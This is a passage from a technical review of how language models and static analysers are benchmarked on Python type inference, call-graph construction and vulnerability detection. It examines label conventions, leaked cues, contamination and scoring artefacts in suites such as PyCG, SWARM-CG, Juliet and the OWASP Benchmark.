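Bharmal concludes that fine-tuning improves the models' ability to infer types. But much of the gain seems to come from learning how this dataset labels types.

The `Any` labels again give the clearest evidence. After fine-tuning, Codestral matched 92.9% of all local-variable labels. Even if it got every other local variable right, it must have matched at least 83% of the `Any` labels to reach that score, up from about 4% before fine-tuning. So it learned to answer `Any` where Pyre had inferred nothing more specific. This raises the score but makes the model less useful to a programmer who wants to know the type.

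Some of the changes on individual types seem to come from learning how the labels are spelled. Codestral matched 1 of 104 `subprocess.Popen[Any]` labels before fine-tuning and 102 afterwards. The model probably already recognised `Popen`, Python's standard way of starting another program, but left out the `[Any]` before fine-tuning.

Other gains may reflect better analysis. Codestral went from 376 to 555 correct out of 617 on `Optional[str]`, the type of a value that is either text or `None`. To get this right, a model has to detect that a value can be missing. However, both models got worse at the plain type `object`. Bharmal gives the example of a wrong answer for the line `instead = object()`, where `object` is clearly correct, and suggests that fine-tuning had biased the models toward more specific types.

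The dataset's split makes such habits easier to learn. Most test projects have files in the training set, so a model can pick up a project's class names and style before the test. Wei and colleagues instead kept whole projects apart, which they argue gives a more realistic result. They also tested on the source code of three type-inference tools, which their model had not seen in training. On common types, the older Type4Py model scored 50.3% on their test set from ManyTypes4Py but 32.1% on the three new projects. They think Type4Py did better on the first set because it had trained on some of those files. Their own model scored 81.4% and 83.0% on the same two sets.

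Bharmal reports TypeEvalPy scores only for the models before fine-tuning. Scores after fine-tuning could have helped show what the models learned, because TypeEvalPy consists of hand-checked programs from a different source. Higher scores would suggest that the models had become better at inferring types, while unchanged or lower scores would suggest that they had mainly learned ManyTypes4Py's conventions.

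Learning conventions can be useful in itself, since a team may want new annotations to match its existing ones, but no team would want `email` annotated as `Type[RegisterForm]`.

### Why missing annotations rule out precision

Bharmal does not report precision, because developers leave many items without annotations and a missing label does not make an answer wrong.

Suppose a developer annotated three of the ten variables in a file, and a model predicts a type for all ten and matches the three annotations. Its precision is 100% if the evaluator ignores the other seven predictions and 30% if the evaluator counts them as wrong. The true precision could be anywhere in that range, because there are no annotations to check those seven against.

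Missing annotations are common. Even in the test set that Wei and colleagues selected for its quality, developers had annotated fewer than 60% of the items that could have a type. TypeEvalPy avoids this problem because its makers labelled the relevant items in each program.

Bharmal's questions covered only labelled items, so the models had no opportunity to give extra answers. The score is the share of these items that a model got right, so it doesn't measure accuracy on a whole file. That could be quite different if developers tend to annotate items whose types are easier or harder to work out than the rest.

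### How often developers' annotations are wrong

The 78.3% figure from *The Evolution of Type Annotations in Python* counts commits made despite type errors, not wrong annotations, though it is usually cited as evidence that developers' annotations are wrong.

The study also found a correlation of 0.704 between the number of annotations in a project and the number of type errors a checker finds. The researchers take this to mean that annotations help reveal errors. They probably do, but large projects tend to have more of both, so the correlation would be positive even if annotations revealed no errors.

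The same study makes a more direct comparison using 434 commits that only added annotations. The number of type errors rose in 81 commits, fell in 34 and stayed the same in 319. Since nothing else changed, each new error must involve an annotation, but that annotation could be correct and have exposed an existing bug.

*PyTy* (Chow, Di Grazia and Pradel, 2024) presents a tool for repairing type errors and gives an example of an error in correctly annotated code and one caused by a wrong annotation. In the first, a developer passed two arguments to a function in the wrong order. In the second, a developer annotated a parameter as `str` but gave it the default value `None`, and the repair was to change the annotation to `Optional[str]`.

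While cleaning ManyTypes4Py, Mir and colleagues found type errors in 40,273 (18%) of the 225,025 files that mypy could check. They removed annotations from these files one at a time, up to ten times per file, until mypy reported no errors. This worked for 16,861 files, and they left out the rest.

This procedure doesn't reliably find wrong annotations. In the example with the swapped arguments, removing the correct annotations would also silence the error, because mypy would have nothing left to compare the arguments with. It can therefore delete correct annotations. It can also miss wrong ones, since an annotation that is too broad often passes a type check.

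None of these figures measures the share of developers' annotations that are wrong. To estimate that share, researchers would have to check a random sample of annotations by hand, as they have done for vulnerability labels.

### Scoring types by whether they fit together

One alternative to exact match is to put a model's predicted types into the code and run a type checker, which needs no labels. Wei and colleagues count the type errors to measure coherence, meaning how well the predicted types fit together.

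They give the example of a line `x = y`, where each variable is equally likely to be `str` or `int`. A model that guesses each type separately may call one variable `str` and the other `int`, and those guesses cannot both be right. Guessing the same type for both avoids the contradiction but does not raise the expected accuracy.

The researchers compared several versions of their system on the same test set:

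| How the system predicts types | Accuracy | Type errors |
|---|---|---|
| Each function or variable separately | 71.7% | 6,876 |
| In random order, using earlier answers | 71.7% | 6,215 |
| In two ordered passes, using earlier answers | 73.0% | 5,087 |
| In two ordered passes, without seeing imports and class names | 64.2% | 6,067 |

Predicting types in two ordered passes instead of separately improved accuracy by only 1.3 points but removed 26% of the type errors. A programmer would notice this improvement much more than the accuracy gain suggests.

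But coherence does not guarantee correct types. The version in the last row was more than seven points less accurate than the one in the first row, yet it produced fewer type errors. A model that predicted `Any` everywhere would cause almost no type errors but give the programmer no useful information. Coherence is therefore useful alongside accuracy but can't replace it.

TypyBench, by Dong and colleagues, reports both kinds of score for 50 Python repositories. Its similarity score gives partial credit for related types. Its consistency score is based on the errors mypy reports when checking a whole repository with the model's annotations in place. The models they tested scored fairly well on similarity but produced many consistency errors. Dong and colleagues conclude that researchers should now focus on consistency across a repository.

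This approach would have helped with some of the problems in Bharmal's test. A similarity score would give some credit for `Popen` when the label is `Popen[Any]`. A type checker should also accept `StringField` for `email` and reject `Type[RegisterForm]`. But a similarity score still depends on the labels, so it would give no credit for a correct answer that has nothing in common with a wrong label.

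### Types seen at run time and types developers intend

Altmayer Pizzorno and Berger scored RightTyper against both the ground truth of small synthetic programs and developers' annotations in real code. In both tests, its type annotations were consistently closer to the labels than those of the static, dynamic and AI-based tools they compared it with.

As a program runs, RightTyper records the first five calls to each function and then samples later calls at random moments. This slows the program by about 27% overall. RightTyper records real behaviour, but turning those observations into good annotations takes further judgement.

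One example is a function `add(a, b)` that returns `a + b`. The program calls it once with two numbers and once with two strings. Annotating each argument as `float` or `str` would cover both calls, but it would also allow a number with a string, which would crash. RightTyper instead writes an annotation that requires both arguments to have the same type.

TypeEvalPy's labels use the simple summary, so for the `echo` program they don't show that the function returns whatever type it receives. A careful developer might want the annotation to express this.

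In another example, a class `Line` has a method that draws the line on a medium. The program only draws lines on a `Screen`, so a record of the calls contains only `Screen`. But `Line` is a kind of `Shape`, and every shape has to accept any `Medium`. An annotation that allowed only `Screen` would break that rule, so RightTyper also checks the parent class and adds `Medium`.

TypeEvalPy's parameter labels record the type the program passed in, such as `Screen`, while developers' annotations usually state the type the method should accept, such as `Medium`. A model can therefore score lower on one test than on the other even if it analyzes both programs equally well.

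## PyCG and SWARM-CG, call graphs of single-feature programs and of real packages

Venkatesh and colleagues used small hand-labelled programs for the call-graph tests in which static tools did better than the language models. The static tools miss many more calls on real packages, and the number missed is harder to measure there because nobody has a full list of the correct calls.

### The test programs

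The PyCG suite began as 112 Python programs in 16 categories. Classes have the most tests (22), followed by imports (14) and dictionaries (12). Each test comes with a short description and its correct call graph. This program is close to one of the dictionary tests:

```python
def first():
    pass

def second():
    pass

table = {"a": first}
table.update({"a": second})
table["a"]()
```

The last line calls `second`, because `update` has replaced the entry for "a". The PyCG tool misses this kind of call.

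Venkatesh and colleagues added 14 tests from the developers of Jarvis, the rival tool presented in *Scalable and Precise Application-Centered Call Graph Construction for Python*. The resulting 126 tests are part of SWARM-CG, a framework for comparing call-graph tools across languages.

SWARM-CG also includes a new JavaScript suite, SWARM-JS, which has 126 tests too. Many recreate Python tests, for example by using arrow functions in place of lambdas. Others cover features specific to JavaScript, such as prototypes. A JavaScript expert checked a random 25 of the tests and found errors, and the team corrected labels in response. Only the team reviewed the other 101 tests.

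### Complete tests, sound tests and empty answers

Each test gets a pass or fail for completeness (no false calls) and another for soundness (no missed calls). Venkatesh and colleagues argue that when a program tests one feature, knowing whether a tool fully handles that feature is more useful than giving partial credit. They also count exact matches, judging each caller separately.

These are some of the Python results:

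| System | Complete (of 126) | Sound (of 126) | Both (possible range) | Exact matches (of 599) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyCG | 107 | 110 | 91–107 | 569 |
| mistral-large | 76 | 79 | 29–76 | 518 |
| gpt-4o | 63 | 75 | 12–63 | 486 |
| codellama-34b | 64 | 23 | 0–23 | 130 |
| mixtral-8x22b | 2 | 65 | 0–2 | 173 |
| gemma2-9b | 120 | 4 | 0–4 | 63 |

A call graph is fully correct only if it is both complete and sound. The study does not report how many tests passed both criteria, but the totals give bounds. PyCG's totals, 107 and 110, add up to 217, which is 91 more than the 126 tests, so at least 91 tests passed both. For mistral-large, at most 76 did. PyCG therefore produced more fully correct call graphs than any of the models.

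Gemma2-9b has the highest number of complete tests in the table and almost no sound ones. An empty call graph is always complete because it contains no false calls. Gemma2-9b's completeness score probably comes more from unreadable output than from leaving out doubtful calls, since it took 1,588 seconds to finish the suite, while the much larger gemma2-27b took 181.

In an earlier study by Venkatesh and colleagues, four models specialised for Python each had all 121 tests complete, but no sound tests and no exact matches. PyCG had 113 complete, so the models would have beaten it if completeness were the only measure.

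Mixtral-8x22b has the opposite problem, with call graphs that are sound in 65 tests but complete in only two. A model can score high on soundness by listing every function in the program as a possible call, because it will then rarely miss a true one.

The all-or-nothing rule also makes small differences look large. In the category for functions that return other functions, mistral-large got 22 of 24 exact matches, but its errors left only two of the four tests sound.

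On the 12 dictionary tests, all of Mistral-large's call graphs were complete and sound, while nine of PyCG's were complete and 11 were sound. However, *PyCG* reports that in 2021 the tool was complete on all 12 dictionary tests, and on 111 of the 112 tests overall. The newer total is 107, even though 14 tests were added, so the results for at least four of the original tests must have changed. The tool, the labels or the scoring may be different now. Corrected labels are plausible, since Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *An Execution-Verified Multi-Language Benchmark for Code Semantic Reasoning*, mention finding errors in PyCG's hand-made labels.

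### Jelly and TAJS on JavaScript

The JavaScript results are less clear-cut:

| System | Complete (of 126) | Sound (of 126) | Exact matches (of 596) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jelly | 49 | 85 | 490 |
| mistral-large | 51 | 54 | 458 |
| gpt-4o | 44 | 64 | 451 |
| TAJS | 119 | 14 | 83 |

TAJS, a static analyser, does not support newer JavaScript features such as classes and arrow functions. It failed with an error on 102 tests, and the empty results counted as complete. Of the 24 tests it could analyse, 17 were complete. This is a respectable share, but those 24 were presumably the programs with the oldest and simplest features.

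Jelly, which combines static analysis with hints from running the code, clearly missed fewer calls than mistral-large, but it may not have produced a larger number of correct graphs. Based on the totals, Jelly could have produced from 8 to 49 correct graphs and mistral-large from 0 to 51.

Jelly may also have lost completeness by reporting false calls from callers that have no entry in the ground truth. In the category for function arguments, it got all 37 exact matches and all ten tests were sound, but only four were complete. Exact matches cover only callers in the ground truth, so the false calls in the other six tests presumably came from callers outside it. The models could not lose completeness this way because their questions, as on TypeEvalPy, came from the ground truth and never covered such callers.

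Mistral-large did worst on classes, where it was sound on only three of 21 tests, while Jelly was sound on all 21. In one test, a parent class calls a method that only the child class defines. To find that call, a model has to combine information from both classes and from the line that creates the object.

### When the answer must include the line

HeaderGen's suite requires more detailed answers than PyCG's, because each label also records where the call happens. In the example at the start of this reference, the correct answer would be that `action` calls `shout` on line 5 and `len` on line 8. The suite reuses PyCG's tests and adds eight about the order of statements.

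HeaderGen got 326 of 357 exact matches (91%). The best model, mistral-large, got 102 (29%), and gpt-4o got 74. Venkatesh and colleagues attribute the drop to the greater complexity of the task, but a model could also analyze `action` correctly and miscount the lines, and the scores do not separate errors in analysis from errors in counting.

The drop from mistral-large's 86% on the PyCG suite is also smaller than it looks. In that suite, a function that calls nothing counts as an exact match if the model gives an empty list. The group's earlier study had 284 items in 121 tests and the newer one has 599 in 126, so roughly 300 of the newer items are probably functions that call nothing. If mistral-large got all of those right, it got about 73% of the others, which is a better figure to compare with the 29%.

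Completeness may not mean the same thing on the two suites either. Two models got no exact matches on HeaderGen's suite, and each had six complete and six sound tests. If unreadable replies had counted as complete, as they apparently did on the PyCG suite, these models should have had far more complete tests.

### PyCG on five real packages

*PyCG* tested three static tools on its small programs and on the five real packages whose call graphs the first author wrote out by hand:

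| Tool | Complete tests | Sound tests | Precision on packages | Recall on packages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyCG | 111 of 112 | 103 of 112 | 99.2% | 69.9% |
| Pyan | 43 of 112 | 36 of 112 | 74.4% | 20.6% |
| Depends | 110 of 112 | 0 of 112 | 98.7% | 14.4% |

(Pyan crashed on two of the packages, so its averages cover three.)

The small tests predicted precision well for PyCG and Depends, and they ranked the three tools correctly on both precision and the share of calls found. But PyCG was much worse at finding calls in real packages than the tests suggested. It missed no calls in 92% of the tests, but it missed 30% of the calls in real packages. The contrast is greater than these percentages suggest, because a test fails if even one call is missing.

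PyCG's recall was between 61% and 69% on four of the packages and 89.7% on the fifth, a face-recognition project. That project mostly uses functions from other packages, and PyCG can record a call to an outside function without having its code. The average recall would be 65% without this project.

The gap exists mainly because PyCG doesn't track built-in types. In `names.append("Ada")`, it doesn't record that `names` is a list, so it can't identify which `append` is called. It also ignores `eval`, the values returned by code outside the program, and the effects of `getattr`, which looks up a method by name while the program runs.

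PyCG is sound on only one of the suite's three tests for built-in types, so the suite does reveal this weakness. But two failures among 112 tests lower the score by less than two points, while real Python programs use lists, strings and dictionaries all the time. In Bouzenia and colleagues' run-time records, methods of built-in types made up more than half of the called functions that PyCG missed. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from the suite's mix of cases, although the researchers did not break down the missing calls in their five packages by cause.

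These missing calls matter for security work. Salis and colleagues used PyCG to check 106 projects for calls to a dangerous function in PyYAML, a popular package for reading configuration files, and found them in 42. PyCG's recall was about 70% elsewhere, so it would be risky to assume that the other 64 projects are safe.

### What handmade and recorded call graphs miss

Salis and colleagues chose small packages for their handmade graphs to reduce human error, so the results are weak evidence about large projects. Checking by hand only the calls that a tool reports takes less work. Venkatesh and colleagues describe an earlier JavaScript comparison that did this. This method can measure precision but not recall, because nobody looks for the calls that every tool missed.

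The alternative is to run the program and record its calls. Helm, Keidel and colleagues (2024), in *Total Recall*, worked out how far such a record can be trusted. Suppose a program has 100 true calls, a recording captures 80 of them, and a tool finds 56 of those 80. The measured recall is 70%. The tool may have found all or none of the 20 unrecorded calls, so its true recall is somewhere between 56% and 76%. In general:

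measured recall × recorded share ≤ true recall ≤ 1 − (1 − measured recall) × recorded share

If the tool reported 70 calls and 56 of them appear in the recording, its precision is at least 80%. The other 14 could be false or could be real calls that did not happen in the recorded runs, so recording more runs can raise this minimum but not lower it.

In practice nobody knows what share of the true calls was recorded, since that would require a full list of them. The limits also hold only if the recording and the static tool start from the same point in the program. Many studies record calls while a project's tests run, and those tests often call internal functions directly. If the program itself never makes those calls, a tool that correctly leaves them out is penalized for missing them. The tests can also make a false call look real. Helm and colleagues conclude that the measured precision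 and recall can be "arbitrarily wrong".

They instead chose one realistic starting point for each of four Java programs and ran it on many inputs. They collected public files, wrote extra inputs for code that had not run, and used a fuzzer, a program that keeps altering inputs to reach new code. The recorded runs still covered only 12% to 65% of each program's branches, though some of the remaining code could not run from the chosen starting point.

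### How much recall varies on real code

Helm and colleagues found that recall depends heavily on what is counted. For Jasml, the smallest of their four programs, three tools using the same algorithm found every recorded method in the program's own package. Their recall fell to 64%, 68% and 37% when the researchers counted individual calls and included Java's standard library.

Methods are easier to find than calls because a tool needs only one route to each method. On Batik, a graphics program, the tool Doop found 65% of the recorded methods but only 30% of the calls. The methods may be enough for a security analyst checking whether dangerous code is reachable, but someone tracing how data moves through a program needs the calls.

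The results for Xerces, an XML parser, show how much a single feature can matter. The program starts by creating an object from a class whose name it looks up in a system setting, a technique called reflection. Three tools could not work out which class it was, and each produced an empty call graph for the program's own package. In a suite of small programs, the same weakness might cause them to fail only one test.

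Missed calls often share a cause. In *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph*, Rafieian, Hicks and Wei (2026) used an AI agent to investigate 1,459 recorded calls that three Java tools had missed. The agent explained 151 directly, and their system matched another 1,227 to those explanations. When they rechecked a sample of the matched calls, 86% had the same cause as their group. Each explanation covered about nine missed calls on average, but some of the Java programs were small handwritten tests, so this ratio is not an estimate for real projects alone. A micro-benchmark with one test per cause would give a rare cause the same weight as a common one.

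Other studies report very different levels of recall. *On the Recall of Static Call Graph Construction in Practice* (2020) found a median recall of 88.4% for real Java programs, using calls recorded from existing and automatically generated tests. *Call Graph Soundness in Android Static Analysis* (2024) found that tools detected only 21% to 67% of the methods that ran in Android apps, even when they used an algorithm that should miss few because it assumes a call could reach any method the class structure allows. For JavaScript, *Automatic Root Cause Quantification for Missing Edges in JavaScript Call Graphs* (2022) used three definitions of recall and found wide variation between programs.

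These numbers cannot be ranked against each other or against PyCG's 70% because the languages, starting points and units differ, but they show that PyCG's drop on real code is not unusual.

### Newer language models on recorded calls

Li and colleagues tested newer models, including several from 2026, on their benchmark TraceEval, which has 10,583 Python, JavaScript and Java programs from more than 1,600 public projects. For each program, GPT-5.4 wrote a short driver that calls the program's functions with specific values, and replaced outside packages with simple stand-ins. The researchers then ran the programs and recorded the calls.

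These are some of the results on the 2,129 test programs:

| Model | Python precision | Python recall | Python F1 | JavaScript F1 | Java F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.7% | 85.3% | 79.1% | 64.8% | 74.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.2% | 84.0% | 66.6% | 53.8% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 56.6% | 71.4% | 63.1% | 54.0% | 69.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 53.7% | 60.8% | 57.1% | 50.3% | 32.5% |
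| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.5% | 37.3% | 49.5% | 32.3% | 13.7% |

Nine of the ten models had lower precision than recall on average, the opposite of PyCG on real packages. Part of the reason is how the labels work. Consider this function:

```python
def save(path, backup=False):
    if backup:
        copy(path)
    write(path)
```

If the driver runs `save("notes.txt")`, the recording contains only the call to `write`. A model that also reports `copy` loses precision, even though `save` can call it. Li and colleagues count such answers among Claude Opus 4.6's main errors and call them hallucinations. That label seems too harsh in general. The driver is part of the program, so a model could infer from it that `backup` is false, but a programmer about to change `copy` would want to know that `save` depends on it.

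Another common error was to name a class where the label has something else. *PyCG* describes a similar problem with Pyan, which adds a call to the class itself, as well as to the method that sets the object up, whenever a program creates an object. These disagreements are about how to write down a call and are weak evidence of whether a model understands the code.

Training on the benchmark's own examples raised the average F1 of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B from 46.6% to 71.2%, close to the 72.9% of Claude Opus 4.6. The training and test programs came from different projects, so the model had not simply memorised the answers. It may have become better at following calls, but it could also have learned the naming rules and which calls a driver tends to trigger.

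Gemini 3.1 Pro scores lower on Java than a Qwen model with only 7 billion parameters, which scores 23.5%. It is hard to believe that Gemini is worse at reading Java, so a problem with the format of its answers seems more likely.

Li and colleagues compared only language models, so their results do not show whether newer models now outperform PyCG or Jelly. They also do not show how well models handle whole projects. The code is real, but the programs average about 40 to 60 lines and three recorded calls, and most of the rejected files were ones for which GPT-5.4 could not write working stand-ins. The 24-model study also used small programs, with no prompt longer than 1,287 tokens (words or pieces of words). Neither benchmark tests whether a model can find the relevant files, which it would have to do first in a real package.

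### Suites written by a tool's own authors

PyCG's developers wrote most of the tests on which it beat the language models. Venkatesh and HeaderGen's other developers assembled the suite on which HeaderGen scored 91%. This could favour their tools, even unintentionally, because people tend to write tests for problems they have already thought about.

The risk is greatest for HeaderGen. Its developers extended PyCG's analysis to follow the order of statements, and their eight new tests check that ability. The published comparison includes no other static tool. Eight tests are too few to explain HeaderGen's lead over the models, but it may not reach 91% on tests that someone else wrote.

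PyCG's suite has no conditions or loops. This keeps the labels clear, but it also suits PyCG's analysis, which ignores them by design. Such simple programs can fail to reveal false calls. PyCG reported a false call in only one test of its suite, but the Jarvis paper gives an example in which several functions use the same code with different objects, and PyCG mixes up the cases and reports calls that never happen.

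The choice of tests also lowered Depends's score. Every program in the suite includes a call made at the top level of a file, outside any function. Depends never reports such calls, so it was unsound on all 112 tests, though it found 14% of the calls in real packages.

On the other hand, the benchmark retains nine tests on which PyCG misses calls, and Pyan did slightly better than PyCG on assignments. PyCG was also well ahead on the real packages, which is useful support, although PyCG's first author wrote those labels as well.

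SWARM-JS offers a partial comparison, because its authors built neither Jelly nor TAJS. Jelly was sound on 67% of the tests and complete on 39%, well below PyCG's and HeaderGen's scores on suites by their own authors. The gap is consistent with authors' suites favouring their tools, but JavaScript may also be harder to analyse, and some of the Jelly calls counted as false may be correct but missing from the labels.

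Language models benefit from familiarity with a suite too. In the group's earlier study, fine-tuning on programs like those in the suites raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's exact matches on the PyCG suite from 40 to 207 out of 284, ahead of GPT-4's 180. The gain was much larger than on TypeEvalPy. The model had done well on type inference before fine-tuning, so its low score on the PyCG suite was probably due in part to trouble with the instructions or the answer format. PyCG's developers had years to fit their tool to the suite's conventions, while most of the models saw one worked example in the prompt.

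## Juliet and other vulnerability tests written for the purpose

Security researchers have written many more small test programs than researchers working on types or call graphs have. Their best-known collection is Juliet, which the US National Security Agency first released in December 2010 to test static analysers. Version 1.3, from October 2017, has 64,099 test cases in C and C++ and 28,886 in Java. Each case covers one type of flaw from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of mistakes that make software insecure.

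### A flaw and its safe counterpart

Most Juliet cases have one function that contains the flaw and one or more that do something similar safely. Boland and Black, in *The Juliet 1.1 C/C++ and Java Test Suite*, give the usual length as a page or two. This schematic pair follows the format:

```c
void CWE121_Stack_Overflow_01_bad() {
    int source[100] = {0};
    int data[50];
    /* FLAW: data has room for only 50 numbers */
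    memcpy(data, source, sizeof(source));
}

void CWE121_Stack_Overflow_01_good() {
    int source[100] = {0};
    int data[100];
    /* FIX: data has room for all 100 numbers */
    memcpy(data, source, sizeof(source));
}
```

The first function copies 100 numbers into a space for 50, so the other 50 overwrite the memory next to it. The label is known because the author put the flaw there on purpose.

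The 01 in the names identifies the flow variant. Variant 01 is the plain version, variant 03 wraps the same code in `if (5 == 5)`, and others spread it over several functions or files. Black (2018), in *Juliet 1.3 Test Suite*, describes one group of 432 files that combines three number types, three sources of input and 48 flow variants. The suite therefore has far fewer distinct flaws than test cases. *Strategic Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Architecture for Cost-Effective Code Vulnerability Detection* (2026) uses only variant 01 from Juliet, and its samples average 38.5 lines.

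The OWASP Benchmark, from a non-profit security organisation, has 2,740 small Java web programs covering 11 types of flaw. *Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) reports that 1,415 of them contain one real flaw each and the other 1,325 are safe, with one decoy each. In one decoy, the program stores a visitor's input in a table under one key and a harmless word under another, then runs a command built from the harmless word. Two static analysers, CodeQL and Semgrep, both raise a false alarm because they do not track which key the value came from.

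OWASP scores a tool as the share of flawed programs it flags minus the share of safe programs it wrongly flags. A tool that flags everything gets 100 − 100 = 0, the same as one that flags nothing or guesses at random.

### What gives the answer away

The function names and comments in the pair above reveal the answer, as they do in Juliet's own code. For example, one case in *juliet test suite c 1 3*, a copy of the suite on Hugging Face, has a function name ending in `_bad` and a comment beginning with "FLAW". A model could score well by reading these cues and ignoring the rest of the code.

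Careful researchers remove the comments and names that reveal which Juliet programs are flawed. *Harnessing Large Language Models for Software Vulnerability Detection* (2024) deleted the comments from the Java suite and renamed its files and classes, which left 15,174 files, half of them flawed. *VulnLLM-R* (2025) also disguised the other names in the Java code. *ROMEO* (2021), which trained a detector on Juliet programs translated into assembly language, checked whether any cues had survived. In some Juliet cases the only flaw is a suspicious comment, which disappears in translation, so a detector that could still tell the flawed and unflawed versions apart would have to be using a leaked cue. The researchers found no sign of this.

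The direct way to measure what the cues are worth would be to run the same language model on Juliet with and without them. Such a comparison seems to be missing from the literature. The nearest evidence comes from Ullah, Han and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)*. They renamed functions in their own handwritten tests and counted how often a model's correct answer became wrong. Each figure below is out of 36 trials, from 12 programs and three prompts:

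| Model | Random new name | Safe function named "vulnerable" | Unsafe function named "non_vulnerable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| codellama-34b | 3 | 11 | 21 |
| chat-bison (Google's PaLM 2) | 3 | 8 | 20 |
| gpt-3.5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| gpt-4 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

(CodeLlama's figures count one prompt twice, and the random names used a different set of programs from the misleading ones.)

Random names made little difference, but misleading ones often changed the answers of the two weaker models and changed GPT-4's less often. Juliet's names are accurate, so they would raise a model's score. The experiment is good evidence that some models from 2023 relied on names, but it does not measure how many points Juliet's names add.

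Renaming also leaves the repeated templates in place. If researchers fine-tune a model on a random part of Juliet and test it on the rest, the model has probably seen near-copies of most test programs.

### Public answers and contamination

Language models have had many opportunities to see both suites in training. Juliet is in the public domain and is part of a public collection of over 450,000 flawed programs described by NIST (2025), the US standards institute. OWASP released version 1.2 of its benchmark in 2016, with a file listing the correct answer for every numbered test.

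The test numbers also appear inside the OWASP programs. Test 171, for example, reads a web header called "BenchmarkTest00171", so a model that had memorised the answer file could recall the label without analysing anything. *ZeroFalse* (Iranmanesh et al., 2025) prints an extract from its model input that still contains one of these numbers. Probably few models have memorised all 2,740 answers, but changing the numbers and repeating the test would be an easy check.

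Xiong and Zhang turned off web browsing so that their models could not find the answers online. When they ran 50 tests both ways, the model recognised 43 false alarms without browsing and 41 with it. Browsing therefore gave no visible advantage, although the check can't detect answers the model memorised in training.

### GPT-4 on contest programs and real functions

*How Far Have We Gone in Vulnerability Detection Using Large Language Models* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tests 16 language models on both artificial and real flaws, using a benchmark called VulBench. The artificial part has 108 programs from capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into deliberately flawed software. The real part has 108 items from Big-Vul (a dataset whose automatic labels are often wrong), 100 from MAGMA (which puts known flaws back into full-size programs), and 139 from two other datasets. For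 Big-Vul and the two other datasets, the researchers used samples that people had already checked by hand.

These are the results for two models when asked whether a function was vulnerable, after seeing five examples. The last column estimates what they would get under OWASP's scoring rule:

| Model | Code | Precision | Recall | F1 | OWASP-style score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Contest | 35.6% | 75.0% | 48.3% | about 47 |
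| GPT-4 | Real | 50.9% | 11.1% | 17.5% | about 2 |
| Llama 2 70B | Contest | 18.3% | 98.9% | 30.9% | under 10 |
| Llama 2 70B | Real | 47.2% | 83.7% | 58.1% | under 10 |

GPT-4's F1 was much lower on real code than on contest code, while Llama 2's was much higher. Llama 2 called almost everything vulnerable, so its F1 rose mainly because a larger share of the real functions are flawed. The precision of models that nearly always answer yes suggests that this share is roughly 17% for the contest functions and 45% for the real ones. The estimates in the last column use these shares.

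Even after correcting for the case mix, GPT-4 could partly separate flawed from safe functions in the contest programs but did hardly better than guessing on the real ones. The drop is especially surprising because the contest code was not easy to read. The researchers had to reconstruct it from compiled programs, which loses the original names and structure.

SecLLMHolmes, the test set by Ullah and colleagues, has 48 handwritten programs in C and Python, with three flawed and three repaired programs for each of eight flaw types. GPT-4 did best of the eight models, with 27 correct answers under the simplest prompt and 43 under the best of 17 prompts. It reached 43 with four prompts, all of which included worked examples of the same type of flaw. Its best score without examples was 41.

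The real-world part has 30 items, a flawed and a repaired version for each of 15 vulnerabilities in four open-source projects. All 15 became public in 2023, after the models' training data ended. Every model got several items wrong, and the models often labelled repaired versions vulnerable. The worked examples no longer helped, even though they showed the same types of flaw. Some of GPT-4's 43 correct answers may therefore reflect how similar the examples were to the tests.

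SecLLMHolmes has only 15 real vulnerabilities, so it would be weak evidence by itself, but its results are consistent with VulBench's. Both studies used models from 2023, so they provide little evidence of how well newer models handle real code.

### Sorting a static analyser's warnings

Static analysers raise so many false alarms that researchers now often give a language model each warning with the code and ask it whether the flaw is real. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measure how well this works, and two of them use both artificial and real code.

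Iranmanesh and colleagues gave ten models 1,974 CodeQL warnings from the OWASP Benchmark and 58 from seven real Java projects. They tried a short prompt and a longer one that traced the suspicious data through the program and explained the type of flaw. F1 here measures how well a model finds the false alarms:

| Model | OWASP, short prompt | Real, short prompt | OWASP, long prompt | Real, long prompt |
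|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.8% | 62.1% | 81.1% | 95.5% |
| Grok 4 | 83.0% | 65.5% | 91.2% | 92.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.2% | 61.5% | 91.0% | 37.2% |
| Mixtral-8x7b | 12.8% | 55.3% | 21.7% | 76.9% |
| Calling every warning false | 42.0% | 75.3% | 42.0% | 75.3% |

The last row is calculated from the share of false alarms in each set. False alarms make up 27% of the OWASP warnings but 60% of the warnings from real code, so dismissing every warning gets a much higher F1 on the real-code set. This difference accounts for most of Mixtral's apparent improvement on real code.

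Eight of the ten models scored lower on real code with the short prompt, but only five did with the long one. Part of the reason is that the short prompt included the whole program for OWASP but only a few lines around each step for the real projects. The difference in scores between artificial and real code depended heavily on what the researchers showed the models.

GPT-5 went from seventh place on OWASP to first on the real projects, and Gemini from second to last. Gemini's fall seems to be weaker evidence of overfitting than Iranmanesh and colleagues suggest. They take it as a clear sign that models can overfit to features of artificial tests, such as comments and descriptive names. Gemini recognised only eight of the 35 false alarms from the real projects, but it never dismissed a real flaw. Two projects account for 29 of the 35, so at least 21 of its 27 misses came from them. The labels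 are also uncertain, because the researchers decided which warnings were false by comparing them with the fix for one known vulnerability. A warning about a different, undiscovered flaw could count as a false alarm.

Xiong and Zhang tested three models, both with a single prompt and inside agent programs such as SWE-agent, which let a model open files and gather evidence over many steps. Besides OWASP, they used 50 CodeQL warnings from real Java projects. For Claude Sonnet 4, they added 50 from C and C++ projects whose fixes came 10 to 12 months after its training data ended. This table gives the share of false alarms each model removed:

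| Test set | Claude Sonnet 4, one prompt | Claude Sonnet 4, SWE-agent | GPT-5, one prompt | GPT-5, SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP | 77% | 94% | 79% | 86% |
| Real Java | 61% | 64% | 86% | 89% |
| Real C and C++ | 36% | 95% | not tested | not tested |

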